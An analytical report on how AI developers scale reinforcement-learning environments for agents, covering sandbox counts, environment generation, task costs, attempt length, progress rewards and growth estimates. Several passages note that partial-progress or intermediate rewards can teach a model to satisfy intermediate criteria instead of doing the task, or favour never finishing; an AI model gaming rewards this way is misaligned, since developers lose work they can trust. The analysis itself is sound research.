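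The two later reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), report scale as the number of *sandboxes* running at once. A sandbox is a computer system in which an agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it.

| | V3.2 (December 2025) | V4 (June 2026) | V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of agent training | 85,267 tasks | hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once in one cluster | millions of sandboxes at once |
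| Longest sequences | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Specialist models behind the final model | six main subjects | more than ten models | more than 40 models |

The number of sandboxes running at once is a poor measure of breadth. It equals the number of attempts that start each hour multiplied by the hours each attempt takes. A million sandboxes could mean 4 million fifteen-minute attempts starting each hour, or 100,000 ten-hour attempts. Many of the sandboxes may also be copies of one environment, because the usual training method compares several attempts at the same task.

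The number of specialists is slightly more informative. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for different subjects, then trains the final model to imitate them all. But V4's specialists differed in how long they reasoned as well as in subject, so an extra specialist doesn't always mean an extra subject.

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of V4.1's gains in *post-training*, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, to data and environments that are larger, more varied and easier to check. It made no major changes to the training algorithm. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks, V4-Flash scored 7.0% and V4.1-Flash scored 31.2%. The whole increase can't be attributed to the environments, because V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained differently before post-training.

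These reports give only one figure for reinforcement learning's share of computing. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much computing for V3.2's post-training as for its *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training therefore took more than one eleventh of the total for the two stages.

### How LongCat built 10,000 environments

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (January 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives a more direct count. Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 environments from over 20 domains, with up to 32,000 copies running at once. Running copies outnumbered distinct environments, so counts of sandboxes can overstate breadth.

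Meituan's software builds the tool-using environments automatically:

1. Starting from a description of a domain, it writes a set of tools and the databases they work on. It tests the code and repairs it, and more than 95% of the designs end up working.
2. It draws a graph of which tools need information from which others. In a hotel-booking domain, for example, the tool that cancels a booking might need a number that only the search tool can supply. Each graph has more than 60 tools.
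3. It picks a chain of connected tools, fills the databases so that the chain works, and writes a task that the chain would solve. Tools it has already used become less likely to come up again.
4. It checks that the grading rules accept correct solutions and reject incomplete ones, and it enlarges the environment by adding more tools around the chain.

Ten thousand environments spread across 20 domains would average about 500 per domain. Many of those would share tools and differ mainly in their data and the order of steps. He et al. found that new content in a familiar world helps much less than a new world, so the number of domains may matter more than the number of environments.

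Before reinforcement learning, Meituan also trained the model to plan. It took records of completed tasks, generated several alternative actions at each decision, and taught the model to reason about them and pick one. The model may therefore compare options because it learned to imitate examples of doing so, even if planning earned no extra reward during reinforcement learning.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, describes reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 coding tasks, alongside environments for web development, terminal work and general tool use. Training on code also improved results on other kinds of task. Xiaomi had more tasks than DeepSeek had listed a month earlier, but most of them were coding tasks.

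### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable figures for environments, attempt lengths or the share of computing used for reinforcement learning. Most of what outsiders know comes from suppliers, job advertisements and leaks to the press.

For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI developers and environment suppliers in early 2026. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Neither figure gives the cost of training on environments, because the first is a plan under discussion and the second covers far more than reinforcement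 learning.

In February, a manager at the data company Scale AI, whose customers include Google DeepMind, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That is a fast change in what customers order, but Scale's mix of work doesn't measure any developer's computing budget.

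Later in the year, ChinaTalk reported that American companies were selling Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to a Forbes estimate of what the six largest Chinese developers spend each year on all data-labelling services. There is no separate estimate for environments. The sales suggest that some breadth spreads from one developer to another, because suppliers can sell the same environment several times. American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

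### What a task costs, and what buyers ask for

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A complex software task might cost $20,000, but that was rare. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went to building the environments.

A copy of a simple website cost around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a product like the messaging app Slack costs about $300,000. But a copied app can support hundreds of tasks, and spreading $300,000 over 300 tasks adds only $1,000 to the cost of each. Reusing a copy is therefore the cheapest way to add tasks, but it adds less breadth than building a new one.

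Maths and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. By early 2026, demand was growing for training tasks based on office work, such as filing expenses, updating customer records and making spreadsheets. Interviewees also described growing interest in longer tasks, and one supplier expected agents to carry out whole jobs across several browsers and tabs. An office job with many steps can still require little looking ahead, since each screen may show what to do next.

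Buyers don't want unlimited variety either. One researcher said tasks should resemble each other and use common skills. Such tasks are easier to learn from, but the more they have in common, the more likely one set of routines will handle them all.

### Why length is expensive

Longer attempts use more computing, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks and therefore benefits if developers think expensive ones are worthwhile. They assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, and a price of $15 per million tokens, which xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model. With 500,000 tokens per attempt, the cost is

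64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.

They also assumed that a developer would use each task five times across different training runs.

| Tokens per attempt | One use | Five uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 5,000,000 | $4,800 | $24,000 |

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated from their own experience that a typical attempt in frontier training was about 100,000 tokens long. They projected 500,000 tokens a year later by extending a trend, measured by Epoch AI, of transcripts growing fivefold annually.

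Breadth and length draw on the same computing budget. At these prices, $10 million pays for using about 20,800 tasks once each with 500,000-token attempts, or about 2,080 tasks with 5-million-token attempts.

The estimate uses a sales price, which may be well above a developer's own cost. It also assumes that every token costs the same. In a standard transformer, the computation for each new token uses all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much of this work. DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced this work by using only 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, which it selects with a lighter calculation. V4.1-Flash then cut the long-term storage needed for looking up earlier tokens to an eighth of V4's. Changes like these make long attempts more affordable.

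Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task to avoid wasting compute on poor tasks. Prices in early 2026 were still mostly below that, and the newer figures cover total spending rather than the price per task.

### Rewards for partial progress

Long tasks can also waste compute because the model often fails them. The usual training method runs a group of attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and scores zero, none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

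Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculated how often every attempt in a group fails. With eight attempts per task, this happens in 66% of groups if the model's chance of success on each attempt is 5%, and in 92% if it is 1%. Running 64 attempts would lower these figures to about 4% and 53%, but would take eight times as much compute.

Their solution is to give credit for progress, which requires a way to measure it. For each environment, a program first creates the finished work, such as a shop's complete, correct sales records. It divides the work into stages, writes the records into files, and damages the files in known ways by removing, duplicating or scrambling entries. The agent has to repair the files and produce the finished work. Since the program has the correct version of every stage, it can grade the agent's files at any point.

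An attempt receives the reward

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ,

where Φ is progress from 0 to 1. A stage can't earn more credit than any stage it depends on. Suppose three stages, worth 30%, 30% and 40% of the total, must come in that order. An agent that completes the first, half-completes the second and appears to complete the third gets half credit for the last two. Its progress is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.65, and its reward is about 0.16.

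In one group of eight attempts, two ended with incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one finished everything but never submitted it. All eight would have scored zero if only success were rewarded, but with progress rewards, training could favour the attempts that got furthest.

This makes long tasks easier to learn but can also encourage caution. If only success counts, a strategy that always completes 80% of a task but never finishes earns nothing, while one that finishes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.1 on average. With the progress reward, the first earns 0.2 and the second 0.125. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference can reverse in this way for agents that act partly at random.

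Progress rewards may also reduce the value of foresight, because the designer has already worked out which intermediate results lead to success and the agent can earn reward by finishing one stage after another. Their system limits this problem by basing the reward on the final state of the files. An agent can undo some of its work to take a better route and still receive the same reward if the files end up the same.

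NVIDIA's guide to training agents describes a cruder example scheme, with a reward of 0.1 for choosing the right tool and 0.2 for a valid intermediate file. NVIDIA warns that too many such rewards can teach a model to meet the intermediate criteria instead of doing the task.

Hu and colleagues built 1,170 environments in seven domains. Gemini 3.6 Flash took a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt in these environments, compared with 0.5 to 2 minutes in five earlier public collections. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on the new environments raised its best-of-five success rate by 65%, to 0.28, on the computing and maths parts of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks. This matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

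The programs that generate these environments can lengthen a task by adding records or stages that depend on earlier ones. Adding records creates more work without requiring the agent to plan further ahead. Adding dependent stages comes closer to requiring such planning, although an agent may still manage by taking the stages one at a time.

### Imitation, segments and penalties for thinking

Developers also train models to copy recorded attempts, as well as rewarding whole attempts. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes 16,665 environments in 40 professional domains, where attempts averaged 32 steps and about 76,000 tokens. One of the models trained to copy recorded attempts in these environments, without reinforcement learning, improved from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a test of professional work.

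A model that learns by copying is corrected on each action according to whether that action matches the recording, so it doesn't have to discover that an early choice caused a failure much later. In a smaller comparison, the researchers trained only on attempts that scored at least 0.7. Successful attempts like these contain few examples of bad early choices and their consequences.

The final stage of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training is similar. The model makes its own attempts, and the specialist models correct it at every token. If a specialist learned foresight from long tasks, the final model can acquire the resulting behaviour without facing a delayed reward itself. This is amortised planning if the final model learns only to produce the specialist's choices, but it may learn to plan if it also copies the specialist's written comparisons of options.

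Cutting a long attempt into segments more directly limits which consequences affect the reward. Suppose a developer divides a 500,000-token attempt into five equal parts and rewards each one only for what happens within it. A shortcut in the first part then earns its full reward even if it causes trouble in the fourth. The model has practised on a long task, but no reward reflects consequences more than 100,000 tokens later.

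Even without segments, training can favour short attempts by accident. When a system collects attempts as they finish, the quick ones arrive first and dominate the early training data. Interruptions have a similar effect if the system restarts unfinished attempts from the beginning. With a 10% chance of interruption each hour, 90% of one-hour attempts would finish uninterrupted, but only 35% of ten-hour ones would. DeepSeek-V4 avoids this by saving every token, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek could also discard some of the short attempts that finished early.

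Some of the pressure towards brevity is deliberate. V4.1-Flash's training subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of reasoning tokens, up to a limit. The user can request an effort level from 1 to 100, and the penalty is smaller at higher levels. This is the kind of running-time penalty that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour heuristics.

The model nevertheless does better when it reasons for longer. Raising the effort level from 25 to 100 increased its score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, from 66.0% to 74.2%. It used about 2.5 times as many tokens across the tests. Most of the gain came before the highest setting, and the last increase in effort made attempts at agent tasks 1.6 to 1.8 times as long with little improvement. Longer reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if the extra success outweighs the penalty.

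### Tasks that developers can't replay

Reinforcement learning works best when a developer can run the same task many times from the same starting point. Developers can easily copy a software project, but not a live shop or a court case. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) uses this difference to explain why models improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can't all practise at Amazon's real checkout, so developers have to build copies of it.

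Building a business or winning an election is much harder to reproduce in training. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can go back to see what a different early decision would have done. Planning should have the greatest advantage in these tasks, because early choices constrain later ones. The essay argues that such tasks need models that learn efficiently from little experience. Developers are betting instead that skills from replayable tasks will carry over.

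Research on training environments is moving toward broader and longer tasks but hasn't gone far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (May 2026), sorts existing environments into eight areas, including games, code and web research. It lists long and open-ended environments among the directions for future development.

### Longer in tests than in training

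The length of the tasks a model can complete in a test differs from the length of the tasks it trained on. The gap is hard to measure because METR's 27 hours is the time skilled humans take, while Hu and colleagues' 12.4 minutes is the time an AI agent spent working.

Models can work past their training length if software manages what stays in the context. DeepSeek-V3.2 could handle 128,000 tokens, and more than 20% of its web-search test cases went over that limit. Managing the context raised its score on BrowseComp, one of those tests, from 51.4% to 67.6%.

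Models run on longer contexts than they were trained on may do worse than they would with longer training. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models may deteriorate if developers train them on short contexts and then run them on long ones. In DeepSeek's experiments, raising the token limit to 1 million during reinforcement learning continued to improve results on very long tasks. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, and versions with longer horizons also scored higher.

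Training tasks can't be too long for a model's current ability, because the model needs some successes to learn from. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one person suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time will complete six-hour tasks once in 64 attempts and half-hour tasks about 70% of the time. It would therefore learn most from tasks that take between half an hour and six hours. These limits are less sharp in practice because success depends on more than length, and rewarding progress raises the upper limit by making failed attempts useful.

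### Estimated pace, December 2026

The number of distinct environments in a leading developer's training grows an estimated fourfold a year, though anything from roughly twofold to tenfold is plausible. The number of domains probably grows more slowly, perhaps doubling each year.

The number of sandboxes DeepSeek reported at least doubled between June and September, and its number of specialist models grew about fourfold. But the sandbox counts reflect task length and repetition as well as breadth, and the June count covers only one cluster. Domain counts rose from more than 20 in Meituan's January report to 40 in the October study of professional work, but different groups drew up the two lists. Differences in definition alone can change these counts as much as a year of growth. For example, DeepSeek's count of 1,827 generated environments and Meituan's count of 10,000 were published within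 about two months of each other.

The length of a training attempt, measured in tokens, grows about fivefold a year by the best estimate, with a range from twofold to eightfold. This estimate relies mainly on the trend that Erdil and colleagues cited in August 2025. DeepSeek's maximum length rose nearly eightfold between December and June, but a maximum can rise sharply while the length of typical attempts changes little. The 76,000-token average in the October study is below what Erdil and colleagues reported for frontier training more than a year earlier, so public research may be a poor guide to what the leading developers do.

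Both growth rates are unlikely to continue together without much cheaper computing. Each year, four times as many environments and five times as many tokens per attempt would require 20 times as much generated text, if the number of tasks per environment and attempts per task stayed the same. OpenAI's projected research computing only doubled from 2025 to 2026. Cheaper tokens, fewer attempts per task or a larger share of computing for reinforcement learning would have to make up the remaining factor of ten. Otherwise, developers will have to choose between adding environments and lengthening attempts.
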